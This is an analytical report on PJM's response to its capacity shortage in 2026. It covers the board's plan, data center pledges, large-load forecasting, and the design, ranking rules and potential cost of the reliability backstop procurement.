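A PJM spokesperson told Kramer that the White House had not invited PJM to the event. PJM reportedly had no part in drafting the Statement, according to Hug. Early that afternoon, PJM posted on social media that it was reviewing the principles. Its board met at about 3 p.m. and approved a plan of its own, with one member abstaining, according to PJM's *Board of Managers Meeting Minutes* (2026).

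The board had not written this plan in response to the White House. It was already discussing a draft on 8 January, four days before Trump's post, and it drew on 12 proposals from the CIFP consultation, none of which had won consensus. In the letter announcing its decisions, the PJM board directed staff to:

- start work immediately on a backstop procurement, without waiting for a third short auction;
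- create a faster route to connection, by August 2026, for new plants that have a state's support, including plants that large users bring themselves;
- write rules by the end of 2026 under which new large users without their own generation would lose power before other customers in a shortage;
- tighten the demand forecast and let states review the large users in it;
- study, in the first half of 2026, whether PJM's markets give investors enough reason to build.

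It also asked for comments by 30 January on whether to extend the price collar. The board declined to limit how many data centers could connect.

The board and the signers agreed on the need for an emergency purchase, and both wanted to direct its cost toward suppliers whose demand was growing. But the board set no date for the auction and thought its design needed more discussion, while the signers had called further discussion unnecessary. Six days later, David Mills, the board's chair and PJM's interim chief executive, discussed how to proceed with PJM's members for two hours. He began with the question of whether a September auction was feasible, the American Public Power Association reported.

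The signers also offered curtailment as a way for data centers to avoid paying for the new plants. The board instead made early curtailment the default for new large users that don't bring their own generation, and would still charge them for capacity in the regular auctions. It reasoned that exempting them would shift costs to existing customers without lowering the price, because capacity was so short that the price would stay at its maximum anyway. The board left open whether to treat these users differently in the backstop procurement.

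The board soon adopted the signers' position on the price collar. PJM's *Proposal to Extend The Price Cap and Price Floor* (2026), filed with FERC on 27 February, stresses that the board acted independently after reading hundreds of comments, but also cites the support of the White House and all 13 governors. The board probably did have its own reasons, since it already doubted that high one-year prices would get plants built, but it would have struggled to refuse a request from every state it serves.

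### First reactions

Neil Chatterjee, a former Republican commissioner at FERC, told Kramer that data centers should embrace the plan because they would pay their fair share. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had already proposed something similar during the CIFP consultation. Together with the power plant owners Constellation and Talen, they asked for a backstop procurement that would offer prices for several years.

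Sharma Frank expected the effects to be uneven within the technology industry. Companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon can afford a 15-year liability, or can build their own plants to avoid it. Smaller firms that rent out data center space often have fixed-price contracts with their tenants, and could not absorb the charge or easily avoid it.

She also saw a risk for the owners of existing plants. The collar would limit what they earn from capacity, and new plants whose construction costs were already covered could sell energy cheaply. If the expected data centers were not built, prices could fall far enough to close some of the older plants the administration wanted to keep open. That would take a large forecasting error, because PJM expects so much data center growth and was already so short of capacity.

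In a February presentation, the consumer advocates for Maryland, Pennsylvania and Delaware asked PJM to add the protection of residential customers to its stated goals for the procurement, which covered reliability, long-term contracts and faster connections. Jeff Dennis, who directs the Electricity Customers Alliance and formerly worked at the Department of Energy, said the plan seemed to address only one part of the problem. He warned that a lack of long-distance transmission lines and trouble getting permits were also holding back new plants.

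Two of the signers, Governors JB Pritzker of Illinois and Phil Murphy of New Jersey, wrote to PJM's board that the plan must not "sabotage" the growth of clean, cheap energy and that states needed more influence at PJM (Governors of Illinois and New Jersey, 2026). They also said they had been clear "time and again" that ratepayers must not bear the burden of large new users.

PJM (2026) answered in February that it did not recall receiving a letter from them that said so. It added that it understood the difficult position of governors who invite data centers for their economic benefits and then face the price increases. The reply was pointed, but it identified a real weakness in the governors' case. PJM doesn't decide where data centers go, and several of the states asking it to control the cost had been competing to attract them.

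FERC's commissioners responded with both enthusiasm and caution at their meeting on 22 January, according to Camacho (2026), in *FERC commissioners praise efforts to address PJM reliability crisis*. In June, the PJM Governors Collaborative (2026) thanked PJM's staff for their work on the Statement and pressed for a guarantee that ordinary customers would not lose power before large data centers did.

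### The companies' pledges

Trump announced a nationwide agreement, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in his State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on 4 March, according to the EPA (2026).

The signers promised to build, bring or buy "new or otherwise additive" generation to meet all of their data centers' needs and to pay for the grid upgrades required to serve them, the American Public Power Association reported. According to TechInformed, they also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, to pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity, and to make backup generators available in emergencies. The promise to pay for unused power is the most valuable to other customers, who could otherwise have to pay for a plant built for a data center that closes early.

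Nothing in the pledge enforces these promises. Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* describes it as non-regulatory. In the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), a collection of statements from the signing, one supporter praises the pledge's "voluntary nature". In the same collection, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, says the companies are making themselves accountable to Trump and the American people. A utility or state could hold a company to its promise only through a contract or an approved rate.

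xAI made the most specific commitment at the signing, to develop 1,200 MW as the main power source for its supercomputer, but that project is in the Memphis area, outside PJM. Inside PJM, the pledge could reduce the number of companies that pay for the emergency auction, because a signer that brings enough new capacity for its data center would meet the Statement's condition for avoiding the charge. The cost would then fall on companies that had not done this, including some of the smaller firms that Sharma Frank was worried about.

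Trump expanded the pledge on 23 July to include data center developers, power providers, governors and state legislators. By the end of August, nine weeks before the midterm elections, his tone toward the public had changed. As local opposition to data centers grew, he wrote that communities should refuse them only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor", according to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026).

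## How load forecasts set the amount to be bought

PJM has to decide how much new capacity to buy before anyone knows how many data centers will open. A forecast that is too high raises prices for one delivery year in a regular auction, but in the backstop procurement it could leave someone paying for an unneeded power plant for up to 15 years.

A small forecast error can also greatly change the amount to be bought, because that amount is a small difference between two large numbers. A 1% error in a requirement of about 156,000 MW is 1,560 MW, nearly a quarter of the shortfall in the July 2026 auction.

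### From a utility's request to the forecast

PJM forecasts ordinary demand from economic data and trends such as electric vehicle adoption, and adds large loads separately. A large load is a single new electricity user of about 50 MW or more, usually a data center. Power plants apply to PJM for a connection, but PJM has no queue for data centers, which apply to their local utility. PJM relies on utilities and other suppliers to report the demand they expect, according to its September notice (PJM, 2026). It asks for these reports in July, reviews them in the fall and publishes the forecast in January.

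PJM screened the load adjustment requests for its January 2026 forecast by first sorting projects into "firm" and "non-firm" (Mooney 2025, *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast*). A firm project generally had a service agreement with its utility or a construction commitment, and only firm projects could affect the capacity auctions.

PJM then adjusted for optimistic schedules and for data centers that use less power than they reserve. It assumed that a data center takes at least 36 months to reach full demand after opening and eventually uses 70% of the capacity it requested, unless the utility could support another figure. For a firm 300 MW data center due to open in summer 2027, PJM would count 210 MW, spread over three years. If demand rises evenly, the data center would add about 70 MW to the forecast for summer 2028.

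The 70% figure has some support. Old Dominion Electric Cooperative, a supplier in Virginia, had data showing a rate of about 73%. PJM accepted a higher rate from American Electric Power (AEP), based on its records, and let Dominion Energy use a model checked against past demand.

PJM gave most non-firm projects no weight before 2030 and half weight after that. It then reduced them further because the requests far exceeded what national projections of data center growth could support. PJM estimated that it had about 40% of the country's data centers in 2025, and that up to 30 GW of growth by 2030 was plausible. It also left out a battery factory near Chicago and some other industrial projects, since its economic data already covered that kind of growth.

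The hardest error to catch is counting the same project more than once. A developer looking for a site may apply to several utilities, and each one can report the project's full load. Altoona Mirror's *Pa. power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026) calls these duplicates "ghost projects". A utility can't easily spot them because it sees only its own applications.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

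The large loads that had opened by summer 2025 used more power than PJM expected. A PJM accuracy report (2026) compares demand at the July 2025 peak with the January 2025 forecast. Four zones have published measurements.

| Zone | Forecast (MW) | Actual (MW) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dominion | 4,970 | 5,563 | +12% |
| AEP | 1,761 | 1,726 | −2% |
| Commonwealth Edison | 546 | 623 | +14% |
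| Public Service Electric & Gas | 289 | 255 | −12% |
| Total | 7,566 | 8,167 | +8% |

This is evidence against the idea that PJM always overestimates data centers, but the test was fairly easy because the forecast was only six months old and most of these data centers were probably already running. The backstop target depends on a forecast for two years ahead, and much of the demand in that forecast comes from buildings that are not yet finished.

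PJM's forecasts for later years have changed a lot. Its 2025 forecast showed the summer peak growing by about 70 GW over 15 years, to 220 GW, according to PJM's annual report for that year. The record is still 165 GW, set in 2006. The January 2026 forecast reaches 222 GW by 2036, about four years sooner than the 2025 forecast, but its peaks are lower for every year through 2032.

Utility Dive reported that PJM lowered its forecast by about 4 GW for summer 2027 and 4.4 GW for summer 2028. The first cut reduced the calculated shortfall for 2027/28 from about 6.6 GW to 2.6 GW. PJM had held the auction for that year only a month earlier, using the older, higher forecast. The new forecast came two days before officials announced the White House plan, which the larger shortfall had prompted.

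*A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*, a commentary from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, described the revision as a sign that PJM's check on commitments was working. It suggested that the deficit might become a surplus by 2027 and questioned the talk of a crisis. But the check accounts for only part of the reduction. For summer 2026, PJM attributed 0.7 percentage points of the reduction to large loads and 0.6 points to weaker assumptions about the economy and electric vehicles. Even with the lower forecast, the July 2026 auction for 2028/29 fell 6,831 MW short.

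Analysts at Jefferies, an investment bank, interpreted the January cuts differently. They thought data centers were behind schedule but demand for them was as strong as before.

In a July 2026 letter, PJM's board still forecast about 70 GW of new large load by 2038, according to Kasznica, Cooper and Landau (2026), in *PJM’s proposal to FERC targets data centers and other large load customers*. This figure covers only large loads, whereas the 70 GW in the 2025 forecast was growth in total peak demand. It is also much less certain than the near-term numbers, because PJM includes non-firm projects in the later years.

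### The test for counting a project

The Statement of Principles called for PJM to count only large loads with a serious commitment. PJM was already doing much of this, since its November 2025 screening had kept projects without a service agreement or construction commitment out of the capacity auctions.

PJM later proposed a stricter test than the Statement, which had given a signed agreement and collateral as alternative examples. PJM's *Manual 19* (2026), a presentation on its forecasting rules, includes a February draft that requires a financial commitment in addition to a service agreement or construction commitment. Collateral, a significant investment in infrastructure, or a long-term contract for power would count as the financial commitment.

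For the forecast due in January 2027, PJM also asks utilities for each project's owner, location and permits, and whether the developer controls the site. PJM may discount or reject a request if this information is missing. Utilities must also ask customers whether they have applied elsewhere. If a developer has asked four utilities for the same 400 MW and plans to build only once, PJM would normally count 100 MW in each place. This depends on honest answers, and under the February draft, utilities did not have to ask about projects that already had a service agreement or construction commitment.

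State regulators can now comment on the requests before PJM receives them. A regulator that doesn't respond waives its chance to comment, and PJM will accept a request the regulator disagrees with as long as PJM sees both views.

PJM also hired Charles River Associates, a consultancy, to make an independent forecast with a range of outcomes. If the utilities' total is above the range, PJM uses the consultant's figures instead, but if the total is below the range, a utility can keep its own lower number. The check therefore guards against overestimates more than underestimates, which matters when a low forecast would save a utility's customers money.

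In July 2026, PJM proposed a registry of large loads and a plan to cut their power during shortages, according to Aton (2026), in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*. On 9 October FERC accepted the registry but rejected the curtailment plan. The registry should make it easier to spot a project that appears in two places. PJM has since proposed studying large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. That would give PJM its own view of data center applications for the first time.

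### Deriving the target

The calculation starts with the regular auction:

initial target = reliability requirement − capacity already committed

For 2028/29 this is 156,013 − 149,182 = 6,831 MW of unforced capacity. PJM then subtracts new supply that data centers or their utilities have arranged for themselves:

final target = initial target − qualifying new supply

PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), a June draft of the plan, lists three ways to qualify:

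- a signed contract between a new large load and a new power plant;
- a new plant for that load in a utility's state-approved plan;
- a commitment by the large load to cut its own use when PJM needs it, generally through the 2032/33 delivery year.

In each case, the large load must be due to start using power by 2028/29. A contract with an existing plant doesn't count, because it would add nothing to the region's supply. If a zone arranges more new supply than its forecast large load, it can't use the excess to lower the target for other zones.

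PJM originally planned to finish the procurement in 2026. Under its amended plan, described in an October notice (PJM, 2026), bidding opens on 1 March 2027, and PJM will recalculate the shortfall with newer information. Utilities must report how much firm large load they expect before bidding opens. Bidding closes on 28 March, but PJM won't set the final target until 28 April, so developers must make binding offers without knowing whether PJM wants several large plants or hardly any.

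### From 14.9 GW to 630 MW

In April 2026 PJM estimated that it would need to buy 14.9 GW of unforced capacity, according to *Key Implications of PJM’s Newly Released Proposal for its Backstop Procurement Process*, an analysis by the consultancy Ascend Analytics. Ascend expected this to take more than 20 GW of actual plants. By July the target was 6.831 GW.

That first drop probably came mostly from a change in method, not from data centers changing their plans. The June draft tied the target to the shortfall in a single auction, for 2028/29, and left later growth mainly to private contracts. PJM published no new long-term forecast between April and July, and it still projected a possible shortfall of 50 to 60 GW within the next decade.

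The second drop came from lower forecasts. In early November, Jefferies analysts said the procurement could be as little as 630 MW after utilities reduced their large-load forecasts (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). PJM has not set a new target.

Forecasts alone would produce that result only if the reliability requirement fell by about 6,200 MW. At the 2029/30 multiplier of 0.9232, the forecast peak would have to be about 6,700 MW lower, or roughly 4%. One large gas plant could then meet the whole target, and many plants would be too big for it. Under its June draft, PJM would not accept part of a plant or buy more than the target, so a 1,000 MW combined-cycle plant, rated at 780 MW, couldn't win a contract.

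A smaller forecast would not necessarily have lowered ordinary capacity prices. With 6,200 MW less demand, supply in the July auction would have been about 99.6% of the requirement. On PJM's demand curve, that level of supply still corresponds to a price well above the $325/MW-day cap.

### Did forecasts shrink because someone has to pay?

Ascend predicted in April that forecasts might become more conservative once they had financial consequences, and that PJM might buy much less than it had estimated. The reasoning is sound because when a utility overstates demand before a regular auction, customers across PJM share the resulting price increase. Under the backstop plan, PJM divides the cost between zones based on reported growth, so an inflated forecast mostly raises costs in the utility's own area.

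The prediction came true, but other things changed at the same time. By September utilities were working with a new request form, a stricter definition of a firm project and the question about duplicates. They also knew more about which projects would be late. With a three-year ramp, a one-year delay can remove a third of a data center's eventual demand from the 2028 forecast, even if the company still plans to build all of it. PJM had already cut its 2028 forecast by 4.4 GW in January, before anyone faced a backstop charge.

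The timing is also a problem. Under the June draft, PJM would have divided the cost using its January 2026 forecast, which utilities could no longer change. Only the amended plan, filed on 29 October, divides it based on newly reported growth. If Jefferies used the requests that utilities had presented a month earlier, those utilities could not yet have counted on lower numbers to reduce their share. They may still have expected the rules to change, or worried about having to post credit for data centers that never open.

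The charge may explain part of the drop in forecasts, but probably not all of it. One check would be to compare utilities that face the charge with those that opt out of PJM's auctions, which the June draft exempted. If the exempt utilities cut their forecasts just as much, better screening and delays would explain most of the drop. Another check would be to look at forecasts for the years after 2030. Cuts only to the 2028 numbers would suggest delay or an effort to avoid the charge, while cuts in every year would suggest that many projects were never real.

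### Buying too much or too little

Suppose PJM buys the full 6,831 MW but needs only 630 MW. The plan limits the average price to $555/MW-day, and the contracts pay only the difference between a plant's agreed price and what it earns in the regular auctions. If the regular auction price stayed at $325/MW-day, the extra 6,200 MW would cost up to $230/MW-day, or about $520 million a year and $7.8 billion over 15 years.

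However, extra supply would also lower the regular price once the shortage ended. Each $1/MW-day off that price saves about $50 million a year, so a drop of just over $10/MW-day would save as much as the unneeded contracts cost. Existing power plants would lose that income, and some might close, which would reduce the savings over time. The people who save aren't necessarily the ones who pay for the contracts. If a data center never opens, the June draft allows its share of the cost to pass to other customers in its zone.

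Buying too little keeps the regular price high and raises the risk of blackouts. A September 2026 study for the Pennsylvania PUC, the state's utility regulator, found that in the worst case it modeled, PJM would expect to cut off some customers on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times what PJM's planning standard allows (reported by DiGangi, 2026, in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*). That danger arises if data centers keep arriving faster than new supply. The risk is much smaller if PJM buys only 630 MW because most of the expected data centers aren't coming.

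The harm from buying too much therefore depends largely on whether the missing data centers are late or were never going to open. PJM's January forecast shows peak demand growing by an average of about 6,600 MW a year through 2036. Growth at that rate would absorb an excess of 6,200 MW in about a year, whereas a shortage would take several years to fix because new plants are slow to build. This difference favors buying somewhat more than the lowest estimate, provided that data centers bear the risk that their own forecasts are wrong. If the growth never comes, customers could be paying for the excess into the 2040s.

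In PJM's *Stakeholder feedback on reliability backstop procurement* (2026), staff at New Jersey's utility regulator called for data centers to commit directly to buying the capacity, to reduce reliance on forecasts. PJM is helping data centers and power plants find each other for private contracts, which has a similar effect for companies that volunteer. For everyone else, PJM will set the target from what utilities report.

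## How the backstop auction takes offers and picks winners

PJM already had a rule for emergency purchases of capacity, but it was slow to take effect. According to PJM's *Large Load Additions Pre-CIFP Education* (2025), a staff presentation, PJM had to wait until three regular auctions in a row had left the reserve more than one percentage point below target. It would then declare a shortage and ask FERC for permission to hold a special auction. Bidding would open within four months of the third auction and stay open for six months. Only power plants could take part, and each developer would propose its own contract length, up to 15 years.

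By July 2026 two auctions in a row had failed the test, and PJM had scheduled the next for December. If that one also failed, bidding under the old rule could have lasted until about October 2027. Under its current plan, PJM would pick winners by May 2027, whatever the December result.

PJM's board told staff in January 2026 to speed up the process. Four days later, PJM (2026) told FERC that it would consider the Statement of Principles in revising the rule. PJM filed the new design on 31 July. In September, FERC objected mainly to how PJM would charge for the plants, so most of the rules for bidders remain.

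### Who may offer

PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement*, the design the board approved in July, limits bidding to supply that is new to the grid. Developers can offer a new power plant or battery, or an expansion of an existing one. They can also offer to rebuild a plant that its owner had closed, or had announced it would close, by 10 April 2026. The cutoff presumably stops owners from closing a plant just to reopen it as new.

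Under PJM's April draft (PJM, 2026), owners can't win a contract for keeping an old plant open, renewing a nuclear license, or switching a plant to a different fuel. Some fuel switches can still reduce the amount PJM buys if a data center contracts privately for the extra capacity.

Demand response can compete too, but the terms are hard to meet. A company offering it must identify every site and show contracts covering the full 15 years. The sites generally can't have sold demand response to PJM before. Few factory owners know what equipment they will be running in 2042, so the auction may attract little demand response.

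Every project must be in service by 1 June 2032. The April draft set the deadline a year earlier, which would have excluded more gas plants because of the long waits for turbines.

Under PJM's *DRAFT Manual 18 Attachment F* (2026), an August draft of the detailed rules, a plant can't bid if it already has a capacity commitment when bidding opens. PJM wrote this rule when it expected to open bidding in September, before the December base auction. Bidding has since moved to March, so a developer that sells capacity in December would lose its chance at the longer contract. PJM's list of changes in the amended filing doesn't include this rule. If the rule remains, it will mostly affect projects close to completion, which PJM needs soonest.

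### What a bid has to contain

PJM and its consultant, Charles River Associates, first decide whether a project is credible. The August draft requires the developer of a plant or battery to show:

- control of the whole site, through a lease, purchase or option;
- a construction schedule that ends by June 2032;
- a financing plan, with evidence that talks with investors are past the preliminary stage;
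- a plan for obtaining every permit, though it need not hold them yet;
- a schedule for buying turbines, transformers and other slow-to-arrive equipment;
- experience with a comparable project, its own or a contractor's, in the past ten years (five for batteries).

A gas plant also needs evidence of enough pipeline capacity. A letter of intent is not enough to prove land control or the existence of an equipment order.

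These are pass/fail tests. A developer with all its permits gets no advantage over one that has only a credible plan to get them, if both promise the same opening date. In October PJM relaxed the tests slightly, dropping the land requirement for projects it is already studying and giving developers more time to correct their paperwork.

The developer then states a price in $/MW-day and an amount of unforced capacity for each delivery year. The price can vary from year to year, but the developer can't revise it later. All contracts end with the 2042/43 delivery year, so a plant that opens in June 2028 could have a 15-year contract, while one that opens in June 2032 would get only 11 years.

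The contract guarantees the price but not the amount of capacity PJM will pay for. For a 100 MW gas turbine under contract at $555/MW-day, a rating cut like the latest one, from 67% to 59%, would cost the owner about $1.6 million a year. A bank lending against the contract would have to allow for that risk.

Developers also bear the risk that connecting to the grid will cost more than expected. They must include the cost of any grid upgrades in their bids and can't raise their prices later. Some won't have a final cost estimate from PJM when they bid, so they will probably add a safety margin.

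**The deposit.** Each bidder must post cash or a bank letter of credit:

deposit = 20% × offer price × MW offered × 365 × 3

The deposit for a 1,000 MW combined-cycle gas plant, which counts as 780 MW of capacity, would be about $95 million at $555/MW-day. That is roughly 3% of the construction cost at $3,000 per kW. PJM returns the deposits of losing bidders. Bids are binding, so a developer can't leave the auction partway through to take a better offer from a data center.

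### How PJM ranks the offers

PJM ranks the offers that pass by their first delivery year, earliest first, and uses price only to rank offers with the same first year. An offer at $500/MW-day that starts in 2029/30 ranks ahead of a $300/MW-day offer that starts a year later. This order favors projects that are quick to build, probably batteries and expansions of existing plants, over large new gas plants.

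To compare prices that change over time, PJM calculates a levelized cost, a single price with the same present value as the whole series:

levelized cost = present value of (price × MW) ÷ present value of MW

PJM discounts future years at 9.5% a year. In an example that PJM (2026) sent to FERC in August, a plant's offer price is $91/MW-day in the first two years, $100 in the next five and $110 in the last eight. Its capacity falls from 10 MW to 8 MW over the 15 years. The simple average of the yearly prices is about $104, but the levelized cost is $101.05 because the cheaper early years count for more.

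PJM will pay an average of no more than $555/MW-day across the offers it accepts, weighted by their size. That was the highest price on its demand curve for 2028/29, before the temporary cap held the auction to $325. If an offer would push the average over the limit, PJM skips it for now and can return to it once cheaper offers have brought the average down.

PJM's August example shows the process with a lower limit of $100 and a target of 6,800 MW.

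| Step | Offer considered | Average with this offer | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Offer 1 | $50.00 | accept |
| 2 | Offer 2 | $93.26 | accept |
| 3 | Offer 3 | $105.75 | skip |
| 4 | Offer 4 | $80.50 | accept |
| 5 | Offer 3 again | $90.71 | accept |
| 6 | Offer 5 | $90.63 | accept |
| 7 | Offer 6 | $93.02 | accept, target met |

In a second version, the last three offers are much more expensive. Accepting Offer 6 would raise the average to $106.73, so PJM stops at 6,700 MW and does not buy the last 100 MW.

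Because the limit applies to the average, a single plant can cost much more than $555. Two plants of equal size and contract length, one at $400 and the other at $700, would average $550 and could both win. Customers would then save less from the $400 plant than its price suggests, because it lowered the average enough for the $700 plant to win.

PJM pays each winner the price it offered, whereas the regular auctions pay every seller in an area the same price. This avoids paying $700 to a developer that would have accepted $400. But it also encourages that developer to offer the highest price it thinks PJM will accept, and developers know that the average limit is $555. Competition is the main safeguard against inflated offers, and it would be stronger if PJM needed 630 MW than if it needed 6,831 MW.

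The purchase target is based on the shortage in 2028/29, but PJM stops buying once its purchases reach that amount in any one delivery year up to 2032/33. It could therefore meet the target with plants that mostly open in 2031 and still have a large shortage in 2028. That outcome is likely because the 2028/29 delivery year begins less than 13 months after PJM is due to announce the winners. Lahvis and colleagues cite 40 months for planning and building a gas turbine, so a project starting in May 2027 would be ready in September 2030.

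The August draft also relaxes the June ban on buying more than the target. PJM may now exceed the target when that is more economical than the alternatives, so a 780 MW offer could win even if the target fell to 630 MW.

### What a winner earns

A winning developer must offer its capacity in the regular auctions at a price of zero, which makes the capacity almost certain to sell. Under the backstop contract, called a contract for differences, the developer receives the difference when the regular price is below its bid and pays back the difference when the regular price is above it.

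PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Execution* (2026), a presentation to its members, gives the example of a 50 MW plant with a contract at $250/MW-day. If the regular auction price is $200, the owner earns $10,000 a day from that auction and another $2,500 from the contract. If the contract is at $200 and the auction price is $250, the owner earns $12,500 from the auction and gives back $2,500. In both cases, the owner ends up with the contract price.

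With a contract at $555/MW-day and a regular price of $325, the top-up is $230. A 100 MW combined-cycle plant, which counts for 78 MW, would earn about $15.8 million a year from capacity instead of $9.3 million. Its capacity revenue would total $237 million over 15 years, against a building cost of about $300 million. If the plant opened in June 2032 and had only 11 years under contract, the total would be $174 million. The owner also keeps what it earns from selling energy, because the contract covers only capacity.

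PJM pays the top-up only for capacity that has sold in a regular auction and that the plant can deliver. The top-up is the contract price minus the average price the plant earned in auctions held after the backstop procurement. PJM expects to have held its base auctions for 2028/29 and 2029/30 by March 2027. Plants that open in time for those years could sell only in the smaller follow-up auctions, where prices may be quite different. If the follow-up price were $75, the figure PJM uses in one of its examples, the top-up on a $555 contract would be $480. Few plants will be ready that early, so this should not add much to the total cost.

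### If the plant is late or never opens

A developer that misses its first delivery year gets no top-up and must pay a charge equal to 20% of its contract price. For the 780 MW plant at $555, the charge would be about $32 million a year. PJM passes the money to the suppliers that share the cost of the backstop contracts. If the plant still isn't running after three years, PJM cancels the contract and the charge ends.

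The regular auction also has its own penalty. In PJM's example, a developer sells 49 MW in the regular auction at $200 but has not finished its plant or arranged a replacement. It receives $9,800 a day and pays back $11,760, which is 120% of what it received. The backstop charge on its 50 MW contract at $250 adds $2,500, so the developer loses $4,460 a day in total.

PJM waives the backstop charge if the plant is ready but can't deliver its power because grid upgrades are unfinished. The developer has to show that the plant works and apply to run it temporarily. This seems fair, since a developer has little control over the company building the transmission lines. A late plant still loses income because its contract isn't extended past 2043 to make up for the missed years.

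The 20% charge no longer applies once a plant is operating. If the 50 MW plant in PJM's example could deliver only 45 MW, it would lose the top-up on the missing 5 MW and pay the regular auction's penalty.

The charge is large enough to discourage speculative bids but may not be enough to get every plant built. It is capped at roughly the developer's deposit, or about 3% of the building cost in the example above. If building costs rose by 10% before construction began, a developer might pay the charge and give up the contract. Other suppliers would receive some compensation, but PJM would lack a plant it had counted on.

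### The most the contracts could cost

If PJM bought the full 6,831 MW at the maximum average price, the plants would earn:

6,831 MW × $555 × 365 = about $1.38 billion a year

Over 15 years this comes to $20.8 billion. With the 630 MW that Jefferies analysts consider possible, the maximum is about $128 million a year, or $1.9 billion over 15 years. In both cases the regular capacity market would cover part of the cost. The last two rows of the table show what the backstop charge would have to cover if the regular price stayed at $325/MW-day.

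| Cost at $555/MW-day | 6,831 MW | 630 MW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total capacity payments, per year | $1.38 billion | $128 million |
| Total capacity payments, 15 years | $20.8 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Backstop charge, per year | $573 million | $53 million |
| Backstop charge, 15 years | $8.6 billion | $0.8 billion |

For comparison, the July 2026 auction cost $16.4 billion for a single year. The backstop charge would be larger if the regular price fell. At the current price floor of $175/MW-day, it would be about $947 million a year for 6,831 MW. If the regular price rose above $555/MW-day, the plants would pay money back.

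The 15-year totals assume that every plant opens by June 2028, which is very unlikely. If they all opened in June 2031, the contracts would last 12 years and the plants would earn at most $16.6 billion. But the limit applies to levelized cost, so the total in ordinary dollars could be somewhat higher if developers asked for prices that rose over time. If prices rose 2.5% a year, 15 years of payments would total about $21.6 billion.

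### Why the board rejected voluntary buying

A coalition of PJM's members instead proposed a voluntary subscription, in which buyers would choose whether to commit to paying for new capacity. The proposal won more than two-thirds of the members' vote, weighted by sector, but PJM's board rejected it in July. The board wrote that the proposal had constructive elements but did not give enough assurance that PJM would get enough capacity to cover its shortfall.

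The board is concerned that buyers may hold back and hope others will subscribe, because a new plant makes the grid more reliable for everyone in the region, including suppliers that didn't help pay for it. If enough buyers hold back, PJM will have lost several months and still have the same shortage.

However, the coalition's subscription approach would have tested demand better than forecasts can, and it would not have made any supplier pay for a plant it hadn't asked for.

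The board kept a voluntary option alongside the compulsory one. Charles River Associates is matching data centers with developers for private contracts, in rounds that PJM expected to begin in August and continue for six to nine months. In the spring, PJM asked companies what terms they would accept and received about 450 responses. PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), the June version of its proposal, reports a strong preference for private deals. Developers that find no partner can bid in the auction, and those that lose can resume looking for one.

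The board made its decision when the target was 6,831 MW. If the true need is closer to 630 MW, a voluntary scheme might well have covered it. But if utilities lowered their forecasts partly to avoid the charge, that would support the board's view that buyers hold back when they can.

### Why the auction date moved to September and back

PJM's first schedule, in April, set the auction for March 2027, six months later than the White House and the governors had asked. That month, FERC's chair, Laura Swett, said she was "perplexed" by such a distant date, according to Energy Central, an industry news site.

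In May the board moved the auction up to September 2026. Paula Conboy, the board's chair, said that waiting until 2027 "presents a heightened reliability risk to PJM" (Acharya 2026, *PJM moves up 'backstop' reliability auction to September*). The board also cut the size of the purchase by tying it to the next base auction's shortfall, which Jefferies then expected to be about 9 GW, Utility Dive reported.

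PJM planned to open bidding on 30 September, the last day that would meet the signers' deadline. On 29 September, FERC accepted the plan but suspended it for five months over how PJM would divide the cost and related questions about credit and utilities leaving PJM. PJM then delayed the auction, and Swett criticized the "mess" (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’ as country’s largest grid operator delays power*). FERC had scheduled a hearing on the disputed parts but encouraged PJM to avoid it by filing a new proposal, Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts and Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Procurement Proposal* explains. PJM filed the new proposal on 29 October.

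| Step | July plan | Amended plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bidding | 30 September–21 October 2026 | 1–28 March 2027 |
| Final target | 18 November 2026 | 28 April 2027 |
| Results | 2 December 2026 | 10 May 2027 |

The new opening date falls just after the five-month suspension is due to end. PJM still needs FERC's approval for the amended plan.

Because of the delay, the base auction for 2029/30 will now come before PJM names the backstop winners. Under the July plan, PJM would have named them a week before that auction, so they could have offered their capacity there with a long contract already in hand. The new schedule does give developers an extra week to bid and allows PJM to use a newer forecast.

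### How it differs from the auction the White House described

PJM adopted the main idea in the Statement of Principles, a one-time purchase of new capacity at prices fixed for many years. But it first held another round of consultation, which the signers had called unnecessary, and only the earliest plants would get fixed prices for the full 15 years.

Only sellers bid in PJM's auction, although early news reports said technology companies would bid for power from new plants. A data center can sign a private contract before the auction, but otherwise it has no role in choosing the plants or agreeing to the price.

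The administration also spoke of large "baseload" plants, while PJM treats all types of supply alike after adjusting for reliability. A coal or nuclear developer could bid, but would have to finish by June 2032 and would rank behind any battery that opened sooner, as long as the average price stayed within the limit. The result could therefore be closer to the "all-of-the-above" strategy that Governor Moore called for at the announcement.

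PJM also declined to give the winners a faster connection to the grid. The signers had asked PJM to give winners priority, but under the July design they go through the same studies as every other project. A developer could win a contract in May 2027 and still be waiting for permission to connect when its first delivery year begins.

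## How PJM would divide the auction's cost

At the current capacity price, PJM could have to collect about $573 million a year for the winning plants' top-ups if it buys the full 6,831 MW. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, put the cost at up to $20 billion, Utility Dive reported. But that figure is close to the plants' total capacity income over 15 years, and more than half of that income would come from regular capacity charges, not top-ups.

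### Why PJM can't bill a data center

PJM bills load-serving entities, not their customers. A data center in Ohio, for example, may buy power from a competing supplier, and its contract with that supplier determines how much of PJM's charge it pays.

In a July 2026 letter, PJM's board wrote that state action would be essential. PJM's filing that month also left each state to decide which customers count as large loads when it divides the cost. PJM offered to help by sharing data from its large load registry and billing records.

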